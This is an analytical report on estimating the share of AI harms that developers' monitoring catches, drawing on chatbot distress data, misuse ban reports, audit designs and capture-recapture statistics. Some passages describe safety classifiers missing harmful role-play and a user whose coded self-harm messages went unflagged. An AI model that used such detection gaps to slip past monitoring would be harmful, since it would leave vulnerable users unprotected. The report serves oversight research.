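In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at about that time, so this is roughly 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The shares for psychosis or mania were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages, and those for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT were 0.15% and 0.03%. The categories overlap, so adding the shares would double-count some users and messages.

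To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad replies, had outside experts review its definitions, and applied the guides to ChatGPT traffic. It warns that the results may change materially as the methods improve, and it doesn't report how often the system wrongly flags users or misses real cases. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, false alarms would account for two thirds of the 0.15%. If it missed half of the real cases, the true share could be much higher.

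The 0.15% also measures exposure rather than harm in the template of Mengesha and colleagues, because it describes users in distress, who would be in that state with or without a chatbot. The harm event would be a bad reply, for which OpenAI gives only a relative change. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, a model update cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by about 65%. That could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. Mengesha and colleagues had to fill this gap with assumptions to estimate a trend.

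OpenAI published scores on more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which the new model met the company's standards 91% of the time and the previous model 77%. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it says the error rates don't represent normal traffic. The October figures therefore cover only one of the four stages, flagging within ChatGPT, and include no estimate of how much the flags miss.

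Anthropic has published less about how common such conversations are. In December 2025 it described a classifier that scans chats on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts and shows the user a banner with sources of help. The classifier also flags fiction about suicide, so the number of flags would be a poor estimate even of how many people are in distress. The test scores in the same post measure how well Claude replies, not how often the classifier detects suicidal thoughts.

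### Anthropic's studies of Claude conversations

Anthropic's usage studies come closer to giving rates for individual stages. Sharma and colleagues used a small model to discard irrelevant chats and a larger one to rate the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". The small model kept almost 90% of the relevant chats. The larger model's ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a loose standard because the paper often groups "moderate" with "severe", so a one-step error can move a chat into or out of that group.

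Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. If the discarding step also removed a tenth of these, the corrected figure would be about 0.084%. This small adjustment covers only losses within one week of consumer chats, not any earlier losses.

Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's own safety classifiers. They had a Claude model score how concerning each chat was, treated its scores as the truth, and compared them with the classifiers' flags. The scores and flags broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of similar chats. But the classifiers flagged only 60% of the chats in a group about writing uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged people asking for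 help with their CVs.

These results date from 2024 and show where detection was weak at the time, not how much harm it missed overall. The 31% is not a capture rate, because some chats in the group may have been harmless and Claude may have refused some of the harmful requests. The judge was also another Claude model, which may share blind spots with the classifiers.

Anthropic's published Clio results leave out business accounts and all traffic from other companies' products. Anthropic also runs Clio on some of that traffic for internal safety investigations, so its telemetry covers more than its published studies do.

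In a 2026 pilot, outside researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic ran the analyses with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, and gave the researchers only the grouped results. The researchers were free to publish unflattering findings.

This made the questions independent but not the sample, because the conversations all came from Anthropic's own logs of consumer accounts. The METR sample contained only users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, which protects privacy but can also remove rare harms. Anthropic also withheld or edited some groups that described how people got round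 its safeguards. In the Stanford study, these groups accounted for 4.28% of the conversations reviewed.

The tool can also overcount. If a researcher asks Claude what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will find a fault in every one. Anthropic advises against drawing conclusions about harm from such questions. The outside researchers couldn't read the conversations to check Claude's answers.

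### Reports of banned accounts

Misuse reports describe cases that got through all four stages. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and investigators had found these accounts. The 832 are only some of the accounts banned in that year, chosen because Anthropic knew enough about them to classify their techniques. This selection is an extra stage of loss, and it over-represents attackers who left detailed evidence.

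Guru and colleagues rated 33% of these accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. They accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. For better detection to explain all of it, with the mix of attackers unchanged, Anthropic's capture rate for the riskier accounts would have had to grow about two and a half times relative to its rate for the others. That is a big change for six months but possible, and the report has no capture rates that could rule it out.

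Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers use models mainly in the early stages of an attack. But Anthropic's records show only what attackers asked Claude to do, and some may have used a different model once they were inside.

The case studies are even less suited to counting. Anthropic says its September 2026 report presents the most notable and novel cases it has found, not typical misuse. Case studies are also poorly suited to judging how much of a campaign a developer's logs contain. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-written social media posts led to a much larger operation, with a supposed think tank and a website of copied academic work.

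OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published that October, covers another Russian campaign, which used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's output appeared to be original research by local staff who didn't know who they were working for.

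Developers also get some leads from outside their own telemetry. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools. A developer could use tips about accounts its classifiers missed to help calculate a capture rate, if it recorded who noticed each account first. None of these publications breaks down accounts by who noticed them first, or gives a capture rate measured against a sample of harm collected by outsiders.

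### When the law starts the clock

Laws that require developers to report incidents do not fill the gap, because the deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, not when the harm happens. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, allows 72 hours, also counted from when the developer learns of the incident. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report once it establishes that the system probably played a part, and in general no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. US crash-reporting rules for carmakers have a similar trigger.

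A developer can't report an incident it never notices, so it can comply fully with reporting requirements while missing most of the harm. Developers can also learn of incidents from news stories, lawsuits and complaints, so their reports needn't have exactly the same gaps as their telemetry. But when nobody outside the developer connects a harm to the model, telemetry may be the developer's only way to find out.

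The laws also cover few kinds of harm. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the Californian and New York acts apply to a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. They would not cover an ordinary fraud or a bad reply to a suicidal user. The EU's duties are broader. For high-risk systems, they also apply to the organisations that deploy them, which may see harm that the provider can't, but for the most powerful general-purpose models they apply only to the provider.

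Even reported incidents may not help outsiders measure harm. Neither state law requires the reports to be made public. In the EU, reports go to national authorities or the AI Office, depending on the type of system, and no one has a mandate to combine or publish them.

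## Choosing an independent sample of harm

Nothing counts every AI harm the way a loop in the road counts every passing car, so measuring a capture rate requires another source of verified harm events. Five sources are realistic, and they differ in how many of the four stages of loss they cover. An event is lost if the developer could not see the system, did not keep the log, did not flag the event or did not confirm the flag.

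| Source | Stages it can measure | Main threat to independence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of stored logs | Flagging and review | Reviewers who know what the software flagged | Reading thousands of harmless conversations |
| Planted test events | Flagging and review, plus the earlier stages if testers go through other companies' products | Testers choose the events | Writing realistic cases |
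| Surveys of users or victims | All four | Banned users, and people who never noticed the harm, don't answer | Very large samples when harm is rare |
| Donated conversations | All four | Offenders don't donate | Recruiting donors and protecting their privacy |
| Court, hospital, police and insurance files | All four | Some cases began with a tip from the developer | Access agreements and matching |

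Where the table says "all four", someone still has to look up each event in the developer's records or establish that it isn't there.

### Auditing conversations that nobody flagged

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 stored conversations from one month. Its software flagged 1,000 of them, and reviewers found that 600 of those were harmful. Reviewers then read a random 20,000 of the 999,000 unflagged conversations and find 8 more harmful ones. Each conversation they read stands for about 50 unflagged ones, so the 8 imply about 400 missed events:

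**missed events = 8 ÷ 20,000 × 999,000 ≈ 400**

**capture rate = 600 ÷ (600 + 400) = 60%**

The 95% range is roughly 43% to 78%. It is this wide because a sample that happened to contain 8 harmful conversations could easily have contained 4 or 15. Reading ten times as many conversations and finding 80 harmful ones would narrow the range to about 55% to 65%. Even if a sample of 20,000 contained none, the software could still have missed up to about 150 events, because the upper 95% limit on the rate when no events are found is about 3 divided by the sample size.

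Reviewers' mistakes matter more here than in ordinary work because nearly everything they read is harmless. A reviewer who wrongly marks 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations as harmful would produce 2 of the audit's 8 finds. Without those 2, the estimate would be 300 missed events and a capture rate of 67%. At 5 mistakes in 10,000, there would be about 10 false finds, more than the audit's total. There are so few finds that several people can check each one. Overlooked harm is harder to correct, because finding it means rereading the conversations marked harmless.

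To cover the review stage as well, someone has to re-read the 400 flags that reviewers dismissed. If 40 of them are harmful, the logs contain 1,040 harm events and the capture rate is 58%.

The audit can't measure the two earlier stages, because every conversation in the sample has already passed through them. A fraud committed with a downloaded model, or in a chat that the developer deleted, can't be selected. If only 63% of frauds reach the logs, as in the earlier example, a 60% rate within the logs is 38% overall.

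The cost is manageable for a large company. Reviewing 20,000 conversations at three minutes each takes 1,000 hours, which costs $20,000 at $20 an hour. Clinicians or security experts would charge far more. Facebook's human reviewers cost $2 million a week in 2019, according to figures in ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%*.

An AI model could read the conversations first and pass the suspicious ones to reviewers. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 model set-ups as judges of conversations between people and AI companions, and found false-positive rates from 3% to 90%. Even at 3%, the model would wrongly flag about 600 of the 20,000 conversations. Screening would still save most of the reading, provided that the model seldom discards a real event.

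Some models discard many of the harmful cases. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, tested a model with 120 billion parameters on 898 human-labelled discussions between programmers. It correctly cleared all 696 harmless discussions but caught only half of the 202 toxic ones. A filter like that would leave the audit with about 4 finds instead of 8 and raise the estimated capture rate to 75%. Adding a second model may not help much. When Rahman and colleagues compared two smaller models, the two disagreed on only about 5% of the first model's errors.

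### Two audits of unflagged records

*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) audited Texas police crash reports to count crashes that involved a pregnant person. The state's crash database doesn't record pregnancy, but officers sometimes mention it in their written accounts. A keyword search of 5,018,079 accounts from 2017 to 2025 found 6,840 candidates, and an AI model classified 5,333 of these as describing a pregnant person in the crash.

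The same model checked a random 499,306 of the accounts the search had not returned and marked 45 as pregnancies. Human readers reached a decision on 42 of those and confirmed only 14, so relying on the model alone would have tripled the estimate of missed cases. Scaled up, the 14 confirmed cases give an estimate of about 148 missed crashes statewide, so the search had found 97.3% of the crashes with a documented pregnancy. The model could have missed some too, so people read 1,446 accounts it had not marked, including all 546 it came closest to marking. They found no pregnancies but left one account undecided.

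But officers seldom wrote the pregnancy down. Rafe and Das used birth statistics to estimate how many pregnant drivers should have been in crashes each year, and only 2.6% to 3.1% of that number appeared in the officers' accounts. The estimate is right only if pregnancy doesn't change a woman's chance of crashing, but no plausible correction would close so large a gap. A developer's classifier could likewise catch 97% of the harm in the logs when the logs contain only 3% of all the harm.

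*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. An AI judge looked for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and clinicians read the conversations that it flagged but Ash's safety classifier did not. They confirmed that the classifier had missed such signs in 80 conversations. The chatbot had offered crisis resources anyway in 77 of the 80, so it seldom replied badly when the classifier missed a risk.

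The 80 misses alone don't give a capture rate, because the clinicians did not check the 456 conversations both the judge and the classifier had flagged. A separate blind review of 600 random conversations found 6 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which suggests about 200 in the full 20,000. If so, the classifier caught about 60% of them. But 6 events are too few for a reliable estimate. The 95% range for the total is about 75 to 430, and its lower end is below the 80 misses the clinicians had already confirmed.

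### Facebook's hate-speech figures

In 2021, Facebook's internal estimate of the share of hate speech it acted on was much lower than the figure it quoted in public. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed the internal estimate. She reportedly filed at least eight complaints with the US securities regulator and gave documents to the Wall Street Journal (CNN, 2021).

In a mid-2019 note included in the documents, a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts responsible for 2% of the views of hate speech. In March 2021, another team put the figure at 3% to 5%, according to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carried the start of the Journal's report. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2020 that the company removed 94% of the hate speech it found, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). The 94% matches what Facebook calls its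 proactive rate, which was above 97% by the time the documents came out.

| Figure | What it counts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate, over 97% | Removed hate speech that software found before a user reported it | All removed hate speech |
| Internal estimate, 3–5% | Views of hate speech in posts that automated systems removed | All views of hate speech |
| Prevalence, 0.05% | Views of hate speech | Views of all content |

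All three can be right at once. The proactive rate can rise while the company removes fewer posts. If software finds 95 posts and users report 5, the rate is 95%. If the company makes reporting harder and users then report only 2, the rate is 98%, although three more hateful posts stay up. According to the documents that Fox Business describes, Facebook cut the time its reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced complaints, which made its software look more successful.

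The internal estimate is close to a capture rate, but it is based on views rather than posts. Ranking Digital Rights (2021), a group that assesses technology companies' policies, reported it as action on "as little as 3-5% of hate speech", without mentioning views. If the systems mostly removed posts that few people had seen, the share of hate speech posts they removed could have been larger than the estimate.

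Facebook replied that removals were the wrong thing to focus on. When its software flags a post as possible hate speech, the company may show it to fewer people instead of deleting it. It sets a high bar for deletion partly to protect people who are describing or condemning abuse. Facebook wanted critics to judge it on the prevalence of hate speech, which had fallen by almost half over three quarters. Its *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) explains that reviewers measure prevalence by labeling a sample of the content that people see.

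The reply is reasonable as a defence of how much hate speech users see, but it doesn't rebut the 3% to 5% estimate or give a different one. Prevalence would also be low on a platform where hardly anyone posted hate speech and the company removed none of it.

The accounting firm EY later examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that they were fairly stated under Meta's own criteria. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) lists the measures as content actioned, proactive rate, appeals, restored content and prevalence. They don't include the share of all violating content that Meta removes. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) still described the proactive rate as an indicator of how effectively the company detects violations, about sixteen months after Facebook had conceded that the rate doesn't show what the company misses. Meta has since added precision,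 which averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

The results of a random audit also depend on the people who label the sample. Meta's reported prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in how the company trained its reviewers and organised their work.

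*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a study by an outside team, has since measured removals on Twitter. It used a copy of one day's public tweets from September 2022, each saved ten minutes after it appeared. Native speakers labelled 540,000 of them, three people per tweet, and judged 0.29% hateful. Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone.

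About 20% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, but that isn't a reliable capture rate because harmless tweets had disappeared almost as often. The difference was only about 2.6 percentage points, and its 95% range includes zero. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that most of the removals probably had nothing to do with hate. The sample also leaves out anything Twitter blocked within the first ten minutes, which would make its moderation look worse than it was. Outsiders could do this work only because tweets are public, so they couldn't do the same for most chatbot conversations, which are private.

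An audit could also be made somewhat more efficient by having reviewers read more of the material that software scores as likely to be harmful. In the Twitter data, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores for hatefulness. If half of the 400 missed events in the worked example were likewise in the top 3.2% of unflagged conversations, the best division of the 20,000 readings between those conversations and the rest would shrink the margin of error by less than a fifth, because the other 200 events would still be scattered among some 967,000 conversations.

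### Planting test events

Testers can also write harmful conversations, send them through the system and see how many it flags. They know how many they sent, so they don't have to search through harmless use, and they can repeat the same test every month. If they don't warn the reviewers, the test covers the review stage too. Sending the conversations through another company's product would show whether the developer sees and keeps that traffic.

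The result applies only to the kind of event that the testers planted. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service on harmful messages written by AI models. The service caught 93.6% of the cases written by Anthropic's Claude, 89.5% by Google's Gemini and 67.9% by Alibaba's Qwen. The Qwen set had only 28 harmful cases, so the true catch rate for Qwen could be from 49% to 82%. The service also caught a larger share of overt cases than subtle ones (93.6% against 88.2%) and did better on single messages than on conversations.

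The overall detection rate depends on how common each kind of case is in real use, even when the rate for each kind is known accurately. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of overt requests for help with fraud and 30% of disguised ones. If half of real fraudsters disguise their requests, it catches 60% overall, and if nine in ten do, it catches 36%. Planted events can't show what share of real fraudsters disguise their requests.

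Real users also write things that testers wouldn't think of. Stamatis and colleagues report that one user of the chatbot Ash had agreed with it on a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in this code, the safety classifier didn't flag the messages.

### Asking users and victims

A survey can find harm that a company never logged or avoids looking at. Nearly one in five Instagram users aged 13 to 15 told Meta that they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images (Rozen, 2026, *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude*). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a deposition that most explicit images were sent in private messages, where Meta has to consider users' privacy. He also called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic".

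User surveys are useful for measuring harm, but they have limits. Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook safety engineer who later worked there as a consultant, described a set of Instagram surveys to the US Senate. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Bejar, 2023) reports that 51% of users said they had a bad experience each week, 1% of those users reported the content, and 2% of those reports led to its removal. That is one removal for every 5,000 users with a bad experience. But a bad experience need not break any rule. In Bejar's earlier work at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems that users reported were not technically violations. The survey researchers also cut their estimate of the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week from 24.4% to 13%.

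Survey figures can be high even when prevalence is tiny, because prevalence is the share of views that contain harm, not the share of people who see any. Suppose 0.05% of views show hate speech and someone looks at 1,400 posts a week. If the hateful posts are spread at random, that person has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one that week.

Mistaken answers distort a survey's results most when harm is rare, as reviewers' mistakes do in an audit. If 1 user in 1,000 has been harmed and 1% of the others wrongly report harm, a survey of 10,000 people will produce about 10 real cases and 100 false ones. Investigators would have to follow up every report and ask for the conversation, or at least its date. They would also have to reach people outside the app, since a survey shown in the app misses anyone who has left or lost their account.

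Relatives can report harm to people who can't answer for themselves. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 first-hand and second-hand accounts through a form with questions about which chatbot the person had used and what harm followed. People chose to submit these accounts, so a rate of harm can't be calculated from them. Investigators could still verify each case and check whether the developer had recorded it, which would give a capture rate for harms that families notice and report.

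Some users may donate their conversations, which would let researchers read the exchanges instead of relying on users' memories. A donor's copy may survive after the developer has deleted its log, and donors can include chats from products that the developer doesn't run. But a fraudster won't donate evidence of the fraud, and a user whom the developer has banned may no longer be able to download their conversations. Losing banned users would remove from the sample many of the events that telemetry captured and make the capture rate look too low.

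Donated chats also need careful handling, because people tell chatbots far more about themselves than police officers write in a crash report. Texas had already replaced names and phone numbers in the crash accounts it supplied, and Rafe and Das ran a second automated pass to remove other identifiers. A further check still flagged names, addresses or other identifying details in 37% of the 407 accounts their human readers saw.

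### Using court, hospital, police and insurance files

Researchers have long checked police records of road injuries against hospital records. A hospital admits an injured cyclist whether or not an officer filed a report, much as a road loop counts a car that doesn't transmit. In one study reviewed by Rafe and Das, the police had no record of 45% of the road casualties admitted to Scottish hospitals. In Hyderabad, only 2.3% of non-fatal injuries treated in outpatient clinics had been reported to the police.

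For AI harm, such files could cover all four stages, including harm done with a model running on someone's own computer, but they seldom record whether AI was involved. A bank may record a fraud without knowing that a chatbot wrote the letters. Even familiar causes can go unrecorded. In another study that Rafe and Das cite, police noted alcohol for only 72% of the drivers whose hospital blood tests were over the legal limit.

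Court, hospital and insurance files also have their own gaps. Courts examine evidence closely, but often years later and only in cases that someone thought worth bringing. Hospitals treat injuries but don't see most financial losses, and insurers record only the losses they cover. All three sources overrepresent severe harm, so a capture rate based on them may not apply to milder cases.

A sample of cases is not independent if the developer's own reports started them. In the third quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house, according to Meta. A sample of prosecutions that grew out of those reports would make it look as if Meta captured nearly all the harm, because Meta's own detection had put the cases in the sample. Researchers therefore need to know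 how each case began and leave out any that started with the developer.

Getting access to records may be harder than analyzing them. Only four US states had linked birth and death records to crash reports at the time of the largest study of that kind, and Rafe and Das attribute this to administrative obstacles, since the methods already existed. Linking hospital or bank files to a private company's chat logs would also require the company's agreement or a legal order.

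### Why incident databases are not counters

Public databases of AI incidents are a poor substitute for an independent sample because they record only what somebody publicised, though they are free and already contain thousands of cases. Kumar and colleagues write of their registry of AI agent incidents that "no count in this paper estimates incidence, prevalence, vendor risk, or control efficacy". They note that NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation carries a similar warning about its totals.

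The registry's contents depend heavily on who publishes. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted. Without those 75, the share of these records with real harm rises from 24% to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%. Researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability reports account for 285 of the registry's 487 records but only 5 of its 184 cases of real harm. If one productive researcher stopped publishing for a year, the total number of records would fall even if agents had become no safer.

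The duplicates that Kumar and colleagues merged can't show how many events nobody disclosed, because the sources overlap and were never a random sample. Mengesha and colleagues say news-based databases are also biased towards sudden, dramatic events reported in English. They use such databases as a lower bound on harm, because the true total can't be smaller than the number of verified cases.

Individual records are more useful than the totals. An investigator could take the cases of real harm, verify them and check how many the developer had flagged before they became public. This would give a capture rate for publicised harm, which is probably higher than the rate for harm that nobody wrote about. The investigator would first have to remove any case the developer itself had disclosed. Kumar and colleagues searched companies' own disclosures and threat reports for their registry, so some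 records may be in it only because telemetry caught the event.

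## Matching records and computing the capture rate

An investigator with a sample of verified harm events might try to divide one total by another, as traffic engineers do. That method works at a roadside counter because the station's total includes every connected vehicle that passes.

Dividing the number of a developer's flags by the number of harms in an outside sample doesn't give a capture rate, because the flags aren't a subset of the sample. Some flags are false alarms, and the outside sample misses some harms too. Mengesha and colleagues note that a single authoritative source rarely exists for AI harms. Suppose a developer's software raised 1,250 fraud flags last year, and bank investigators verified 200 frauds from that year in which the criminal used the developer's chatbot. Dividing 1,250 by 200 gives 625%, which is meaningless as a capture rate. If each list had 200 frauds, the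 division would give 100%, even if no fraud appeared on both.

### Looking up each event

The investigators need to take the verified events one at a time and look for each of them in telemetry:

**capture rate = m ÷ n**

The capture rate is m/n, where n is the number of events in the ground-truth sample and m is the number of those that telemetry recorded as harm. If telemetry had flagged 46 of the 200 frauds, the capture rate would be 23%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, would run from 17.7% to 29.3%.

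To estimate the total number of frauds, the developer removes the false alarms from its own count and divides the result by the capture rate. If precision is 92%, the 1,250 flags contain 1,150 real frauds, and 1,150 ÷ 0.23 gives a total of 5,000. Dividing by the two ends of the capture rate's interval instead gives a range of about 3,900 to 6,500.

This range treats the 92% precision as exact, which makes little difference here. If reviewers had checked a random 200 flags and found 184 real, including the sampling error from that review would raise the standard error of the total only from 12.9% to 13.1%. Using the precision of the wrong category would distort the estimate far more. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) measured a classifier that sorts AI security incidents into categories and found that its precision ranged from 13% to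 93% depending on the category. At 13% precision, the 1,250 flags would contain about 160 real frauds, and the estimated total would be about 700.

The same definition of "recorded" must also apply to the 46 and the 1,150. In this example, both counts include every real fraud the software flagged, even if the developer's reviewers later dismissed it. If the reviewers had wrongly dismissed 6 of the 46, the capture rate for confirmed frauds would be 40 out of 200, or 20%. The developer would have to divide its count of confirmed frauds, rather than flagged frauds, by that 20%.

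### The Lincoln-Petersen estimate

This is the simplest form of capture-recapture, a family of methods that estimate a total from the overlap between incomplete lists. Biologists developed it to count animals. U.S. Census Bureau's *How do we Conduct a Post-Enumeration Survey?* (2012) explains it with fish: catch some, tag them, put them back in the pond, and later see how many of a second catch have tags. If 23% of the second catch have tags, the tagged fish are about 23% of the pond. The formula, known as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, is

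**total = events on list 1 × events on list 2 ÷ events on both**

If telemetry contains 1,150 real frauds, the outside sample contains 200, and 46 appear in both, the estimated total is 1,150 × 200 ÷ 46 = 5,000, the same as before.

| | In the outside sample | Not in the sample | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in telemetry | 46 | 1,104 | 1,150 |
| Not flagged | 154 | 3,696 (estimated) | 3,850 |
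| Total | 200 | 4,800 | 5,000 |

Nobody has observed the 3,696 frauds that appear on neither list. Their number is an estimate, which assumes that telemetry flagged the same share of frauds outside the sample as inside it.

When there are few matches, statisticians often use Chapman's version, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one at the end. It gives 4,921 here, and it produces an estimate even when the lists share no events.

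*Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (Račinskij, 2020) sets out the assumptions behind the estimate. The population must be fixed, so both lists must cover the same set of events. Being on one list must not change an event's chance of being on the other. On at least one list, every event must have the same chance of appearing, or the chances on the two lists must be uncorrelated. Neither list may contain false events or duplicates, and the matching must be perfect.

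The US census shows how much work this can take. To check the 2010 count, a separate team listed the addresses in its sample areas without looking at the census address list, and the bureau scheduled later fieldwork to limit contact between the two operations. To check the 2020 count, interviewers asked people where they had lived on 1 April, which kept the population fixed even though people had since moved (U.S. Census Bureau, 2021). The 2020 survey listed homes and people from scratch in about 10,000 blocks and took more than two years.

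### When the same events reach both lists

AI harm will often violate the independence assumption, because blatant cases are easier for everyone to notice. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 frauds are blatant, and telemetry flags 800 of those and 350 of the 4,000 subtle ones. It still flags 1,150 in all, or 23%. But if victims also report blatant frauds more readily, the bank's 200 cases might be half blatant and half subtle, and telemetry would have flagged about 89 of them. The measured capture rate would then be about 44%, and the estimated total would be about 2,600, roughly half the real number.

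*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) rejects capture-recapture for content moderation because a platform's two lists of wrongly removed posts, one from expert audits and one from users' successful appeals, are not independent. An obviously wrong removal is more likely both to fail an audit and to prompt an appeal. The three authors, who work at Meta, consider the resulting estimate unstable "to the point of uselessness", but they base this judgement on theory and ran no evaluation.

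One proposed limit holds even if the lists are dependent. Each confirmed miss is a harm event that telemetry failed to record, so the misses put a ceiling on the capture rate. The bank's sample contains 154 missed frauds. Even if all 1,250 flags were real, the capture rate could not be above 1,250 ÷ (1,250 + 154), or 89%. That is far above 23%, but it would be enough to refute a developer's claim to catch 95%. The ceiling is valid only if the 154 are real misses and the 1,250 include everything the developer caught by any route. If a separate team had caught frauds that aren't in the 1,250, the ceiling would be too low.

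### Drawing the sample at random

Investigators can make the two samples independent by drawing the second at random from a list of the whole population. Epidemiologists call this second sample an anchor stream. Lyles, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics*, describe a retirement community that offers voluntary tests for a disease. Residents with symptoms are more likely to come forward, so the voluntary results are a biased sample. After the day's voluntary testing closes, staff pick residents at random and test them too. The random selection doesn't depend on who volunteered, so the share of sampled cases that voluntary testing had already found is an unbiased estimate of its capture rate.

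The order matters because people who know they have been picked may change their minds about volunteering. For a developer, this means drawing the audit sample after the flagging period ends, so that its reviewers can't take special care over the conversations the audit will check. Lyles and colleagues also require that almost nobody refuses the test, that the test is accurate, and that staff can link each person's two sets of results.

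*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to 1,029 breast cancer patients in the Atlanta area. Hospital reports had identified 64 patients whose cancer had come back. Reviewers then read the medical records of 200 patients chosen at random and found 31 recurrences, 12 of which were already among the 64. The reports had therefore captured 12 of the 31, or 39%.

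| Method | Estimated recurrences | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample alone | 159.5 | 113 to 206 |
| Chapman's version | 159.0 | 120 to 263 |
| Known cases plus scaled-up misses | 161.5 | 130 to 204 |

The method in the last row makes better use of the data. It counts the 64 known recurrences directly and estimates only those among the other 965 patients, who had none on record. The random sample included 188 of these patients, and 19 of them had a recurrence. The researchers scaled the 19 up to about 97.5 for all 965 patients, then added the 64. A random audit of unflagged conversations works the same way.

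In simulations, Doerfler and colleagues gave people with symptoms a 50% chance of entering the first list and everyone else a 20% chance. They simulated 10,000 people, including 1,000 true cases, and randomly sampled a tenth of the people. Chapman's version averaged 1,003 cases and the better method 1,002, so the bias in the first list barely affected either average. The better method's estimates varied less, with a standard deviation of 73 cases compared with 125 for Chapman's version.

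The Atlanta data also show that a few disputed cases can change the results. The people who checked the hospital reports found a recurrence in three patients in the random sample, but the people who read the sampled records did not. Doerfler and colleagues counted these patients as having no recurrence. Counting them as recurrences would raise the capture rate from 39% to 44% and lower the plain Lincoln-Petersen estimate from 165 to 152.

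Random selection ensures independence only within the list that the investigators draw from. It can't add frauds that never reached a developer's logs, or remove from a bank's files the cases that began with a tip from the developer.

### Errors in matching

It can be hard to tell whether a fraud in a bank's files is the same as one in a developer's records. The bank may have a scam letter, a date and the victim's name, while the developer has an account number and several drafts of the letter.

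Missed matches make the capture rate look too low. If the investigators overlooked one true match in ten, their 46 matches are only 90% of the real number. The capture rate should be about 25.6% instead of 23%, and the total 4,500 instead of 5,000. False matches push the other way. If 6 of the 46 were wrong and the investigators had overlooked none, the rate should be 20% and the total 5,750. When both errors occur,

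**capture rate = (observed rate − false-match rate) ÷ (1 − missed-match rate − false-match rate)**

where the missed-match rate is the share of captured events that the search fails to find, and the false-match rate is the share of uncaptured events that it wrongly pairs with a record. With 10% missed and 2% false, an observed 23% becomes 23.9%.

False matches distort the estimate most when telemetry captures few of the events. If the true capture rate is 1% and the search wrongly matches 1% of the uncaptured events, the observed rate is about 2%, and the estimated total is about half what it should be.

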